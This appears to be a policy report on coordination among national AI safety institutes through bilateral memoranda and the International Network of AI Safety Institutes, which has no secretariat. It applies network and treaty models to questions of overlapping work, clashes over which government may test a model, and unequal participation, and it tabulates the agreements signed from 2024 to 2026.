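# Coordination among national AI safety institutes through bilateral agreements, without a multilateral secretariat

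## Institutes, bilateral agreements and secretariats

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by the end of 2024 Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and the European Union had set up or announced bodies for similar work. The institutes cooperate through bilateral agreements, most of them non-binding memoranda of understanding between two institutes or two governments. They also belong to a loose association that ten members launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network, renamed in December 2025). Neither the agreements nor the Network has a secretariat, meaning a standing staff with its own budget and tasks that serves all the members and answers to them jointly. Some suspect that, as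 a result, institutes repeat one another's work, governments will clash over who may test a model, and a few countries do nearly everything. The question here is whether these problems are real and whether a permanent secretariat would solve them.

In this report, a body counts as an AI safety institute because of the work it does, whatever its name. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and the EU's counterpart, the AI Office, never had "safety" in its title.

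### What an institute does and where it sits

Testing models is the institutes' central task. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese bodies and found that their research, standards and international cooperation all grew out of evaluations, which are sets of tasks that testers give a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. In its early evaluations, the British institute checked whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert chemical or biological knowledge that a user might use to cause harm, or carry out long sequences of actions in ways that people would struggle to control. It also checked how easily users could get round a model's safeguards.

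The institutes' mandates are very similar. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine functions drawn from public statements and finds that most of the Network's members intended to perform the same seven, from technical research to promoting safety guidelines abroad. The depth of their work varied much more. In 2024 only the British institute had published substantial evaluations, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would use tests built elsewhere and do no research and development of its own.

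Governments placed the institutes in quite different organisations and gave them very different amounts of money. The table describes the institutes in 2024, combining what CSIS and Araujo and colleagues reported with figures from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing by the Brussels think tank CFG.

| Jurisdiction | Parent body | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | about £50 million a year |
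| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| European Union | the European Commission's directorate for communications networks and technology | €46.5 million to set up |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | unclear |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million set-up grant, 2022 |
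| France | two public research bodies, for metrology and for computer science | unclear |

Most institutes cannot compel anyone to act. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, described it as "not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for release decisions and ruled out certifying any system as safe. Araujo and colleagues explained this choice by arguing that regulatory power brings procedures, scrutiny of those procedures and political quarrels, all of which slow down a small expert staff trying to follow a fast-moving field. But they also argued that rules might be technically sounder if the people who wrote them also ran the tests, and that a comfortable voluntary relationship with industry may make a government less willing to pass binding laws.

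An institute with no power over developers depends on their goodwill. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported in August 2026 that the British institute sees models before their release because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to show them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that month that the government might legislate if the voluntary arrangement stopped working, but it had not done so by October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's latest package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

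The EU AI Office is the exception because it enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires makers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation and, for the most capable models, to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice explains how to meet these obligations. A company may decline to follow the code, but it must then prove compliance in other ways that take more work. CFG argued that the AI Office is not a safety institute at all, since the Commission gave it that role after the fact and companies may be slower to trust a body that can also enforce the law against them. That seems too strict as a definition, because the Office has a safety unit, evaluates models and belongs to the Network. But the concern about trust is valid, and it also applies to cooperation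 between governments. Araujo and colleagues asked how institutes would share information about a model's capabilities when one only does research and its partner belongs to a regulator.

### Why institutes need one another

A company can release a model in dozens of countries at once, but a national institute has only limited authority, and only within its own country. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature".

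The developers are concentrated in very few countries. Of the ten companies that joined the governments at the Bletchley session on testing, eight were American. The other two were Mistral, which is French, and Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner. Nearly every other country therefore depends on models built elsewhere by companies it cannot easily summon. Narayan made the same complaint about Britain in October 2026, saying that much of the technology its economy and national security will depend on is being developed abroad.

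Skilled evaluators are also scarce. In late 2023 the UK government knew of only a small number of private organisations that evaluated the most advanced systems, and most of this testing took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. A year later the more established institutes had some 20 to 30 staff each, according to CSIS, with about 50 expected in the AI Office's safety unit. Teams of that size cannot test every new model for cyber-attack, biology, autonomy and safeguards. An institute saves months when it can use a tested method or a result from another institute.

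Araujo and colleagues noted that if institutes pooled information, companies would face fewer separate requests, but confidential details with possible military uses would be held in more places from which they could leak. Some evaluations draw on secret knowledge about weapons, which is one reason the UK government wanted a state body to run them. Developers also worry about where their data will end up.

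### Four forms of coordination

The simplest form of coordination is an agreement between two countries. The British and American governments signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 under which their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing; the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises it. Two governments can agree on such a text quickly and fit it to their own laws, but a third country gets nothing from it unless one of them shares something with it.

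A member that signs agreements with many others becomes a hub. By late 2024, according to CSIS, the United Kingdom had AI safety partnerships with the United States, Canada and France. Two of a hub's partners may learn of each other's work through it even if they have no agreement with each other, provided that the hub received the information on terms that let it share it, and has the time and will to do so.

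A network brings all the members into one forum, and one of them organises the work alongside its national duties. The United States had this role at the launch of the Network, as ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reported, and the United Kingdom has been Network Coordinator since December 2025. Before the launch, CSIS had compared ways to run the Network and found drawbacks in each. Consensus decisions foster goodwill but make it hard to act. A single leader may seem unfair, while a rotating chair can be ineffective and may favour the interests of whichever country holds it. CSIS proposed that influence should follow contributions, which would have given the American and British institutes the most influence. Its list of trade-offs is useful, but its preference deserves some caution because it argued openly for American leadership and Microsoft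 paid for the report.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a permanent secretariat in Paris whose staff work for all the member governments, which jointly fund them and set their programme. The institutes have no equivalent. They came closest with the international scientific report on AI safety, which the countries at Bletchley agreed to produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The British institute housed a secretariat for him. Its staff worked on an international report from inside one national institute, so this was a hub's contribution and not a secretariat in the sense used here.

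### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The first summit on AI safety was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including China, resolved to support a research network that would complement "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration". They therefore expected cooperation to take several forms before most of the institutes existed. A smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, dealt with testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the group's plan to work towards shared methods and to share results, where this was safe, with other countries in which a model would be deployed.

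Bilateral agreements came next. In their memorandum of April 2024, the United Kingdom and the United States also committed to developing similar collaborations with other countries. That year, the United States opened a technical dialogue with the EU AI Office, and the United Kingdom agreed a partnership with Canada.

On 21 May 2024, at the second summit, the same ten countries and the European Union that had discussed testing at Bletchley adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and promised to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, so that one institute could use another's work. The statement did not specify who would lead the network or how it would make decisions. The list of first members that the American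 government announced in September included Kenya, which had not signed the statement, but omitted Germany and Italy, which had.

The Network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations and named four areas of work:

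- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, with the most relevant results shared;
- testing, where members would build common best practices and might run joint exercises;
- guidance, chiefly shared approaches to interpreting test results;
- inclusion, by which the members meant giving information and tools to countries at every level of development.

The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify all four. The statement contains no budget, voting rule or provision for staff.

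Members kept using bilateral agreements alongside the Network after it began, so the record offers no pure test of bilateral coordination. Pairs operated without the Network only between April and November 2024, and those months are a poor test because most of the institutes were still hiring and some did not yet exist. Since then, a shared method or a missed warning may be partly due to a pair of institutes, the Network, a contract between one institute and one developer, or all of them. The evidence can still show which of these produced a given result, but only if what counts as a fault is defined beforehand.

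### How to recognise the three faults

*Overlap* means that two or more institutes do the same work without need. Showing it would require a case in which two institutes tested the same model for the same risk at about the same time, the later one could have used the earlier one's results, and nobody had planned the repetition as a check. Deliberate replication is ordinary good science, so it would not count. Similar mandates are not enough to show overlap, because they can be read in two ways. CSIS saw the institutes' seven common functions as a good basis for collaboration, whereas Araujo and colleagues feared diminishing returns as each new institute began the same general evaluations. Araujo and colleagues also noted that spare capacity can be a further line of defence, and that their own remedy for duplication, letting each country specialise, would bring complications.

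A *jurisdictional conflict* is a clash over which government may test a model, see the results or set conditions for its release. The Bletchley statement on testing leaves room for such conflicts. Governments there accepted a growing role in seeing that models developed in their countries undergo outside evaluation, but "without prejudice to" the responsibility of other governments to protect their citizens wherever those models are deployed. The home country and the receiving country therefore both have a claim, and the statement provides no rule for deciding between them. A conflict occurs if one government seeks access or results and another obstructs it, or if two governments set conditions on the same release that a developer cannot meet together. Differences between laws are not enough, and neither is a company's reluctance. In April 2024, journalists reported that some developers had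 not given the British institute the access it wanted, which the institute denied. Even if the reports were right, the dispute was with companies and involved no second government.

*Uneven participation* is the easiest of the three to observe and the hardest to trace to a cause. It means large differences among countries in agreements, access to models, staff, money or influence over the common work, most of which can be counted. By Narayan's account, Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He is a minister praising his own government's position, but if he is right, access is very unequal. Bilateral agreements between governments did not necessarily cause that inequality. Some developers told CFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, and the British budget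 was several times the American one before either country had signed an agreement with the other's institute. Showing that the bilateral form is responsible would require comparing countries of similar means and skill that have different agreements, and finding that those with fewer agreements also get less access, information or influence.

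## What theory predicts about pairs, hubs and secretariats

The usual argument against coordinating through pairs starts with the number of agreements required. If each of n institutes has an agreement with every other, they need n(n−1)/2 agreements, because each institute signs with n−1 partners and each agreement covers two institutes. The ten founding members of the Network would need 45 agreements and twenty members would need 190, so doubling the membership would more than quadruple the number of agreements to negotiate and maintain. With a secretariat, each member needs only one link, so doubling the membership from ten to twenty only doubles the number of links.

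The count is right, but it proves less than it seems to because it ignores how much effort each agreement takes and how useful it is. Some pairs may have too little to tell each other to justify an agreement, and signing can become easy with practice. Nearly all investment treaties follow the same general structure, which Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* attributes partly to the model texts with which most investor countries open negotiations. The value of a link also depends on what passes along it, so one link to an institute that has just tested a new model is worth more than ten links to an office with nothing to share.

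### The connections model

The economists Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, worked out when links are worth having and who will keep them up. In their connections model, a direct link gives each of the two parties a benefit δ, a number between 0 and 1, and costs each of them c. A contact two steps away, reached through a shared partner, is worth δ², a contact three steps away δ³, and so on. Indirect contacts cost nothing. A member's payoff is therefore

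u = Σ δᵗ − kc,

where the sum runs over all the other members it can reach, t is the number of steps to each of them, and k is the number of its own links.

A network is efficient if no other pattern of links gives its members a higher combined payoff. Two members must agree to form a link, but either can end it alone, so a network is stable if no member gains by dropping a link and no two members would agree to add one.

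When the cost of a link, c, is below δ − δ², the network that links every pair directly is efficient and is the only stable one. Two members that share a partner already get δ² from each other, and signing directly raises this to δ, so they sign whenever the gain of δ − δ² exceeds c. If c is higher than that but below δ + ((n−2)/2)δ², the efficient network is a star, in which one hub is linked to every other member and there are no other links. If c is higher still, it is efficient to have no links. But members will voluntarily maintain a star only while c is below δ. Above that level, c exceeds what the hub gains from each link, and Jackson and Wolinsky proved that any stable network with any links is then inefficient.

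For ten members and δ = 0.5, these formulas make the full web efficient up to c = 0.25 and the star efficient from c = 0.25 to c = 1.5. But the hub will keep its links only up to c = 0.5.

Suppose that c is 0.3. The full web has 45 links, each worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to each party, so the total is 18. The star has nine links, worth 3.6 in all. Its 36 pairs of outer members also reach each other through the hub, which is worth 0.25 to each party. This adds 18, for a total of 21.6. Only the outer members gain. Each gets 2.2 in the star, compared with 1.8 in the web, while the hub gets 1.8 in both.

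At c = 0.6, the full web would lose 9. The star still yields 16.2 in total, but the hub loses 0.9 because its links cost it 5.4 and bring it only 4.5, while each outer member gains 1.9. A hub with nothing else to gain would begin to drop partners. The outer members could easily prevent this by each giving the hub 0.1, which would cover its loss. Institutes could compensate the hub without money, perhaps with a say over the common agenda or an early look at results.

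Paying the hub can lead the other members to choose a less valuable network. Jackson and Wolinsky considered three members who bargain as equals, so that each outer member pays the hub δ²/3 for connecting it to the other. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the star is worth 1.3 in total, while a triangle of direct links is worth 1.2. But each outer member gets 0.40 in the triangle and 0.37 in the star, so the two sign with each other to avoid paying the hub, and the total falls. An agreement that looks redundant may therefore be a sensible precaution against depending on a hub.

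The star's advantage also depends on the hub passing information on. If confidentiality prevents this, the 36 indirect pairs get nothing and the star at c = 0.3 yields only 3.6, while the full web still yields 18. If a share p of the indirect value gets through, the star yields 3.6 + 18p, so it beats the full web only when p exceeds 0.8.

Jackson and Wolinsky's formula can be extended to include a secretariat, which they did not model. Suppose that ten members each have a link to an office that does no testing but passes everything on. The members have to fund the office, so they bear the cost at both ends of each link. All 45 pairs of members are then two steps apart, which is worth 22.5 in total, and the ten links cost 20c.

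| Ten members, δ = 0.5 | Total at c = 0.3 | Total at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full web of 45 agreements | 18 | −9 |
| Star whose hub passes everything on | 21.6 | 16.2 |
| Star whose hub passes nothing on | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| Secretariat that passes everything on | 16.5 | 10.5 |

On these assumptions, a willing hub always does better than a secretariat, because it has its own knowledge to share and needs one link fewer. The secretariat does best only if links cost too much for the full web (c above about 0.32) and the hub passes on too little of the indirect value (less than about 68% at c = 0.6). The saving in links is therefore a weak reason for having a secretariat. A better reason would be that members trust a neutral office to pass on findings that they would not let another government's institute pass on, though the office has no advantage if they restrict it just as tightly.

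### What the model leaves out

The connections model assumes that a link takes the same effort to maintain however many links a member already has, which is doubtful for institutes with 20 or 30 staff. In Jackson and Wolinsky's second model, researchers write papers together, and each divides a fixed amount of time equally among joint projects. When four researchers work in two separate pairs, each has a payoff of 3. If one researcher from each pair starts a project with the other, those two rise to 3.25, but their existing partners fall to 2 and the total drops from 12 to 10.5. The two take little account of the time those partners lose, so researchers end up with too many links. Institutes might similarly sign more memoranda than they have people to carry out, whereas the link count suggests the opposite danger.

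Power is the largest omission. All ten members in the worked example are equally valuable contacts, whereas only a few real institutes see frontier models before release. The general version of the connections model does let the value of a contact vary, and this alone can shut a country out. Suppose that nine members form a star at c = 0.3 and a tenth, whose information is worth half as much as anyone else's, asks to join. The newcomer would gain 2.2 and the eight outer members a combined 1.0, but the hub would refuse because it would lose 0.05. The model cannot represent a hub that refuses in order to keep a rival weak, or that demands a trade concession in return for a link.

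The model also leaves out distrust. An institute could hold back its worst findings about a company from its own country, and its partner might never know. Nor does the model include the risk of leaks, so it always treats a longer reach as a benefit. Governments that already exchange secret intelligence can presumably link their institutes at little risk, so the risk of a link depends heavily on who the two parties are. Old allies therefore have a head start unrelated to the quality of their testing.

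### Common terms or tailored ones

Research on treaties deals more directly with reluctant and unequal governments. In *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, the legal scholar Blum (2008) thought that most people choose between bilateral and multilateral treaties by political instinct, with internationalists favouring treaties open to all and defenders of sovereignty favouring deals between two states. She accepted that open treaties are attractive because they offer one set of rules that everyone can identify, make it harder for states to pick and choose their commitments, and reduce the risk of competing commitments.

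Blum objected that multilateral treaties often fail to deliver what their designers hope for. Of the 522 deposited with the UN Secretary-General, fewer than half had been ratified by more than a third of UN members. Thirteen states had joined the 1979 agreement on the Moon. Multilateral treaties can also compete. Two of them cover anti-personnel landmines, and a state's obligations depend on which it has joined. Blum left out non-binding instruments, so her figures apply to the institutes only by analogy, and a memorandum needs no ratification. Still, the figures suggest that a common text will not by itself bring in the countries whose participation matters most.

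Bilateral agreements can also produce common rules rather than a patchwork. Schill (2008), in *Investment Treaties*, argued that international investment law is growing into a multilateral system on the basis of bilateral treaties, with more convergence than divergence among them. Institutes that copy one another's agreements and test methods could arrive at common practice in the same way, without anyone in charge. The comparison is limited because investment law has many binding treaties and arbitrators who interpret them, while the institutes have few agreements and no one to rule on what they mean.

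Thompson and Verdier treated the choice between bilateral and multilateral deals as a trade-off between two kinds of waste. They imagined a founder, such as a leading state, that must offer other countries enough to get them to join an arrangement. The founder can offer each country just enough through bilateral deals, but it has to negotiate and maintain many of them. A hundred countries make 4,950 pairs. A single multilateral deal needs only one negotiation, but the founder must offer every member what the most reluctant one requires. Thompson and Verdier called the resulting excess the member surplus.

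Suppose three countries would join for incentives of 1, 2 and 9, and each agreement costs T to negotiate and maintain. A uniform deal costs 27 + T, and three separate deals cost 12 + 3T. The founder can also combine a common deal for the first two countries with a separate one for the third, which costs 13 + 2T. Separate deals are cheapest if T is below 1, the combination if T is between 1 and 14, and the uniform deal if T is above 14. The founder can also leave the third country out if its participation is worth less than 9 + T.

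Thompson and Verdier derived predictions from a formal version of this argument. High transaction costs alone favour a multilateral arrangement, and a high member surplus alone favours bilateral ones. When both are high, founders combine the two forms and leave out the most countries. In the model, tailored deals lose their advantage if the founder cannot tell how reluctant each country is, because every country then has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

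The paper found the expected patterns in four fields: bilateral treaties for foreign investment, multilateral ones for human rights, and combinations for trade and climate. It assigned the costs and surpluses in each field by judgement, so this is a check of plausibility more than a test. Verdier had earlier made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, that states with low compliance costs can join on the terms of the multilateral treaty alone, while others need more, such as bilateral security guarantees from the United States.

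For AI testing, the member surplus is probably high. A government whose companies build frontier models gives up much more by sharing results than a government with no such companies, and a model released in one country affects people in many others. Transaction costs are harder to judge. A non-binding memorandum is easy to sign, but it is hard to tell whether a partner shares what it promised. If that difficulty is serious, we would expect the current mixture of bilateral agreements and a common Network, with many countries outside both. Other explanations also fit, including that governments simply tried whatever arrangements were most readily available.

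The trade-off also varies by task. A test method is useful to everyone in the same form, and sharing it usually has few drawbacks, so common terms suit it well. Access to a company's unreleased model, or to tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons, carries very different risks for different governments, so tailored terms suit it better. A sensible system might therefore use a common forum for methods and bilateral agreements for sensitive models and tests. That division would still leave open whether the forum needs staff.

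### Whether to delegate to a staff

In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), a draft of *Organization without delegation* (2013), Vabulas and Snidal described bodies that have a shared purpose, member states and regular meetings, but no binding agreement or independent secretariat. The Network fits this description closely. They argued that governments turn to such bodies when they want speed and flexibility, prefer to leave some things ambiguous, or are still unsure what the others want. All of this was true of AI testing in 2024, when several institutes hardly existed. But Vabulas and Snidal also warned that a light structure may not be able to handle the administrative burden of complex issues.

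Anne-Marie Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) had gone further, treating networks of officials as a model of good governance. In her account, financial regulators, police investigators and judges deal directly with their counterparts abroad, exchange information and align what their governments do, faster than diplomats could. Vabulas and Snidal thought instead that the better form depends on the problem, which seems right. Officials who all want a sound method for testing cyber capabilities can agree on one among themselves, but when two governments both claim the right to see a model first, one has to give way, and their officials don't have the authority to make that concession.

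Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguished two ways governments can strengthen a common body. The first is delegation, in which states hand tasks to an international agent such as a secretariat. The second is pooling, in which they make decisions collectively and may give up their national veto. Hooghe and Marks saw delegation as an answer to the costs of cooperation, which grow as an organisation gains members and covers more subjects. States can do either without the other. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) describes how members of bodies like the G20 make decisions together without legal obligations and without handing authority to anyone.

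This distinction matters for the three faults that people attribute to pairs. Overlap is largely a problem of information, and a staff with no power could keep a list of planned tests and point out when two institutes are about to duplicate work. Resolving jurisdictional conflict requires a rule or decision that governments will accept, which only some form of pooling can supply. Staff can only partly fix uneven participation. They can train testers in smaller countries and send them papers, but they cannot make a developer or a foreign government open its models to those testers.

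Supporters of formal organisations base much of their case on centralisation and independence. A central office keeps a record of what members agreed, prepares meetings and continues the work when a national institute loses its director or its budget. An office that answers to all the members can also hold sensitive material, chair talks on a dispute or report a disappointing result with less suspicion that it is serving one government. A hub can centralise work, but it can never be fully independent because one of the parties employs its staff.

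However, before a secretariat can start work, its members must agree on a seat, a budget, a director and a list of tasks, which may take a year or more while developers release new models. Later decisions may also be slow if staff need every member's approval before they act.

Money causes disputes because each member benefits from the staff whether or not it pays. Suppose every unit spent on a secretariat brings a benefit of 0.2 to each of ten members. The group gets back 2 for every 1 it spends, but the member that pays gets back only 0.2, so each hopes the others will pay. A fixed scale of contributions can solve this, provided that members agree on the scale and keep to it. The largest contributors will then probably want the most influence. Formal independence does not prevent this. Vabulas and Snidal cited Randall Stone's research on the International Monetary Fund, a formal organisation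 with a large staff, in which states obtain exceptions to strict rules by informal pressure or by using their option to leave.

Staff may also develop aims of their own. They know more about their work than the governments that supervise them, and they have an interest in larger budgets and in tasks that never end. Governments can guard against this by rotating the secretariat among members, which Vabulas and Snidal thought reduces the loss of sovereignty and makes staff easier to control. But members then lose the benefits of an independent office, and each host tends to want more control over the agenda. Members can also save money by borrowing staff. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group that negotiates on climate change, has worked from the UN offices of whichever country held its chair.

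Members may have needed a secretariat even though they did not create one. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) argues, from a statistical analysis of formal and informal organisations founded since 1950, that informal bodies often exist because they let officials in powerful states keep their freedom of action abroad and help politicians get round opponents at home. If this is right, the larger institutes may prefer a loose Network for reasons that do not benefit smaller members.

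A group can also do a great deal without permanent staff. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* traces how the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group moved from occasional crisis meetings to continuous work on many subjects with no secretariat. But these groups can draw on staff in the foreign and finance ministries of large states, and an institute with 25 people has no similar support. Some informal bodies do hand over more authority as they age, which *Informal organizations over time* (2024) tries to explain.

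### Predictions for the institutes

If a lack of agreements causes overlap, institutes with no agreement between them should repeat each other's tests more often than institutes that have one. If institutes with an agreement repeat tests just as often, something else must be causing the overlap, perhaps limits on sharing or a shortage of staff, and further agreements would do little to reduce it.

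The pattern of agreements should show how much work it takes to set up and maintain each one. If it takes a lot, one or a few hubs should have many partners. If it takes little, nearly every pair of countries should have an agreement, and the figure of 45 agreements would matter much less. The two models also differ on which countries will be left out. In the connections model, they are countries with little to offer, such as those with few testers and no developers. In Thompson and Verdier's model, they are countries that would find the terms hardest to meet, which could include rich ones with strict secrecy laws.

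A hub whose agreements let it pass information from one partner to another would probably ask for something in return, such as leadership of the joint work, or become less willing to play the role. If the agreements do not allow this, the hub's partners should know little more about each other's findings than institutes with no partner in common.

Without staff, the Network should first fall behind on work that depends on regular scheduling and institutional memory as it takes on more members and subjects: keeping records, following up between meetings, and getting warnings to everyone quickly. A secretariat should improve this work but have little effect on jurisdictional conflicts, unless governments also agree on a rule for settling them. If some regulators in other fields avoided the work of managing many bilateral agreements just by signing one common text, with little or no central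 staff, the institutes may need a better agreement more than they need a secretariat.

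## What the bilateral agreements say

Whether better agreements could replace a secretariat depends on what the current ones lack. The current agreements are short, and only a few are public in full. For most, the governments appear to have published only a summary or a press release, which may well omit the clauses on secrecy, disputes and exit.

### The documents

The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the first agreement on 1 April 2024. Donelan reported it to MPs in a written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). The UK government published a note of the agreement's key elements, but not the memorandum itself.

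Seven weeks later, the British and Canadian governments announced a partnership in a joint statement, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). They were still working towards a memorandum. They renewed the partnership in October 2026 with a second joint statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The second statement mentions the 2024 announcement and a 2025 growth and innovation partnership, but no memorandum between the institutes.

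Singapore made two agreements on AI safety in November 2024, and its Ministry of Digital Development and Information issued a press release about each. *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) describes a memorandum of cooperation with the United Kingdom. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) describes an administrative arrangement with the European Commission.

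Four more agreements followed in 2026. Australia and Canada published the full text of theirs, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). It seems to be the only complete public memorandum devoted to two institutes. Australia signed an agreement with the United Kingdom in May, which is described in an official summary, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), and a British press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology). *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) announced a memorandum that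 the Canadian and South Korean institutes signed in July. In November, the British and Norwegian governments published the full text of a statement of intent, the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office). It lists six possible areas of cooperation, one of which mentions the institutes.

The dialogue between the EU AI Office and the American institute is looser than any of these. The two sides created it in a few sentences of a long trade communiqué, the USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024).

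| Agreement | Who made it | Main subjects | Joint tests | Staff exchange | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, April 2024 | Two ministers | Evaluation methods, safety research, standards | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | To be explored | Did not exist yet; similar links with other countries promised |
| EU–US dialogue, April 2024 | Joint communiqué | Benchmarks, risks, technological trends | None | None | Did not exist yet |
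| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Two governments | Testing expertise, research, computing, standards | None specified | Measures promised | Support for creating one |
| UK–Singapore, November 2024 | Two ministers | Research, standards, information, testing | Joint development of testing frameworks | Not in press release | Possible cooperation |
| Singapore–EU, November 2024 | Two senior officials | Research, benchmarks, standards, trends | Yes, on general-purpose models | Not in press release | Support |
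| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Two senior officials | Measurement, synthetic content, safeguards, standards | Possible joint projects on methods | To be facilitated | Not mentioned |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Two ministers | Capabilities, risks, testing practice | Joint research on testing | Possible | Support |
| Canada–Korea, July 2026 | Two institutes | Measurement, synthetic content, safeguards, standards | Possible work on methods | Not in press release | Not in press release |
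| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | Two governments | Security standards, information, technical exchanges | Coordinated evaluation to be explored | To be explored | Not mentioned |
| UK–Norway, November 2026 | Two ministers | AI security, testing, cyber security | None specified | None | Not mentioned |

### Promises that recur

Every pair agreed to exchange information and planned some work on how to measure or test AI. Fewer pairs firmly promised to test models together. Singapore and the EU planned to assess the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose models. The British and American institutes promised at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, which they could do without asking a developer for pre-deployment access.

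Canada seems to work from a template. Its memorandum with Australia and the announcement of its memorandum with Korea both describe exchanging information on "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations". Both also include work on synthetic content (images, sound or text that AI has generated or altered) and on the science of measuring AI. Schill saw the same kind of convergence in investment treaties.

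The American government had its own template in 2025. It signed a broad technology deal with the United Kingdom in September, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, and similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October, announced in the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). The British deal and the Japanese one, published as the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), each devote one clause to the institutes. Both clauses cover standards, best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and a better understanding of advanced models, but neither includes joint tests. The British clause adds staff exchanges, and the Japanese clause adds work on uses of AI in particular sectors, to encourage adoption.

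The British deal was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement, so a trade dispute could delay work on AI testing. But the two governments stated that the deal would not affect existing agreements, so it left the 2024 memorandum in place.

Some governments signed agreements before they had an institute. In March 2026 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the agreement with Canada and promised to open Australia's institute by the middle of the year. The institute was still being set up in late May, when Australia signed with the United Kingdom. Canada's institute was not yet in place either when Canada announced its partnership with the United Kingdom in 2024. Signing therefore seems to take little work. If so, the number of agreements is a poor measure of the burden they impose, because that burden comes from the staff time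 needed to do anything under them.

That difficulty may explain why exchanges move towards easier subjects. The EU–US dialogue was supposed to cover benchmarks, risks and technological trends. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) reported that the first meeting, in July 2024, concentrated on watermarking, government computing infrastructure and AI for the good of society, especially weather modelling. These topics are useful, but an institute could discuss all three without revealing anything about a company's unreleased model.

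### Overlap on paper and duplicated work

Canada has agreed to work on synthetic content with both Australia and South Korea. The two agreements overlap, but their texts don't show whether this will lead to duplicated work. Each pair could build its own test for detecting deepfakes when one could have borrowed the other's. Canada could also take a method it had developed with Australia to South Korea, and the second agreement would then save work.

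*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the British institute and the EU AI Office were both responsible for monitoring new risks and developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models. But by March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had evaluated none and had not yet filled the post of lead scientific adviser. Despite their overlapping mandates, they could not yet have repeated each other's tests.

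To prevent duplication later, Thurnherr and colleagues proposed that the two bodies set clear policies on who evaluates which systems. They also suggested consistent metrics and regular meetings to interpret results. They wanted to keep some repetition, because two teams that interpret the same result separately can learn something when the method is uncertain. They also thought each body should handle some sensitive tests alone.

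The partners do not assign a model, a risk or a method to one institute, or give one institute the lead, in any of the published texts or summaries. The British and Canadian governments came closest in October 2026, when they contrasted Canada's strength in research with British expertise in testing, but they did not divide tasks on that basis. The British and Norwegian governments chose two ministries to coordinate their cooperation, which establishes points of contact but little else.

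A lower-level document could still divide the work between institutes. Australia and Canada gave themselves 180 days to draw up a workplan, which might set out each country's tasks. But they did not commit to publishing it, and a third institute that has not seen the plan could repeat their work. Only a list of planned tests that all the institutes can see would prevent this, and the Network's members could keep one even without a secretariat.

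### Money, disputes and exit

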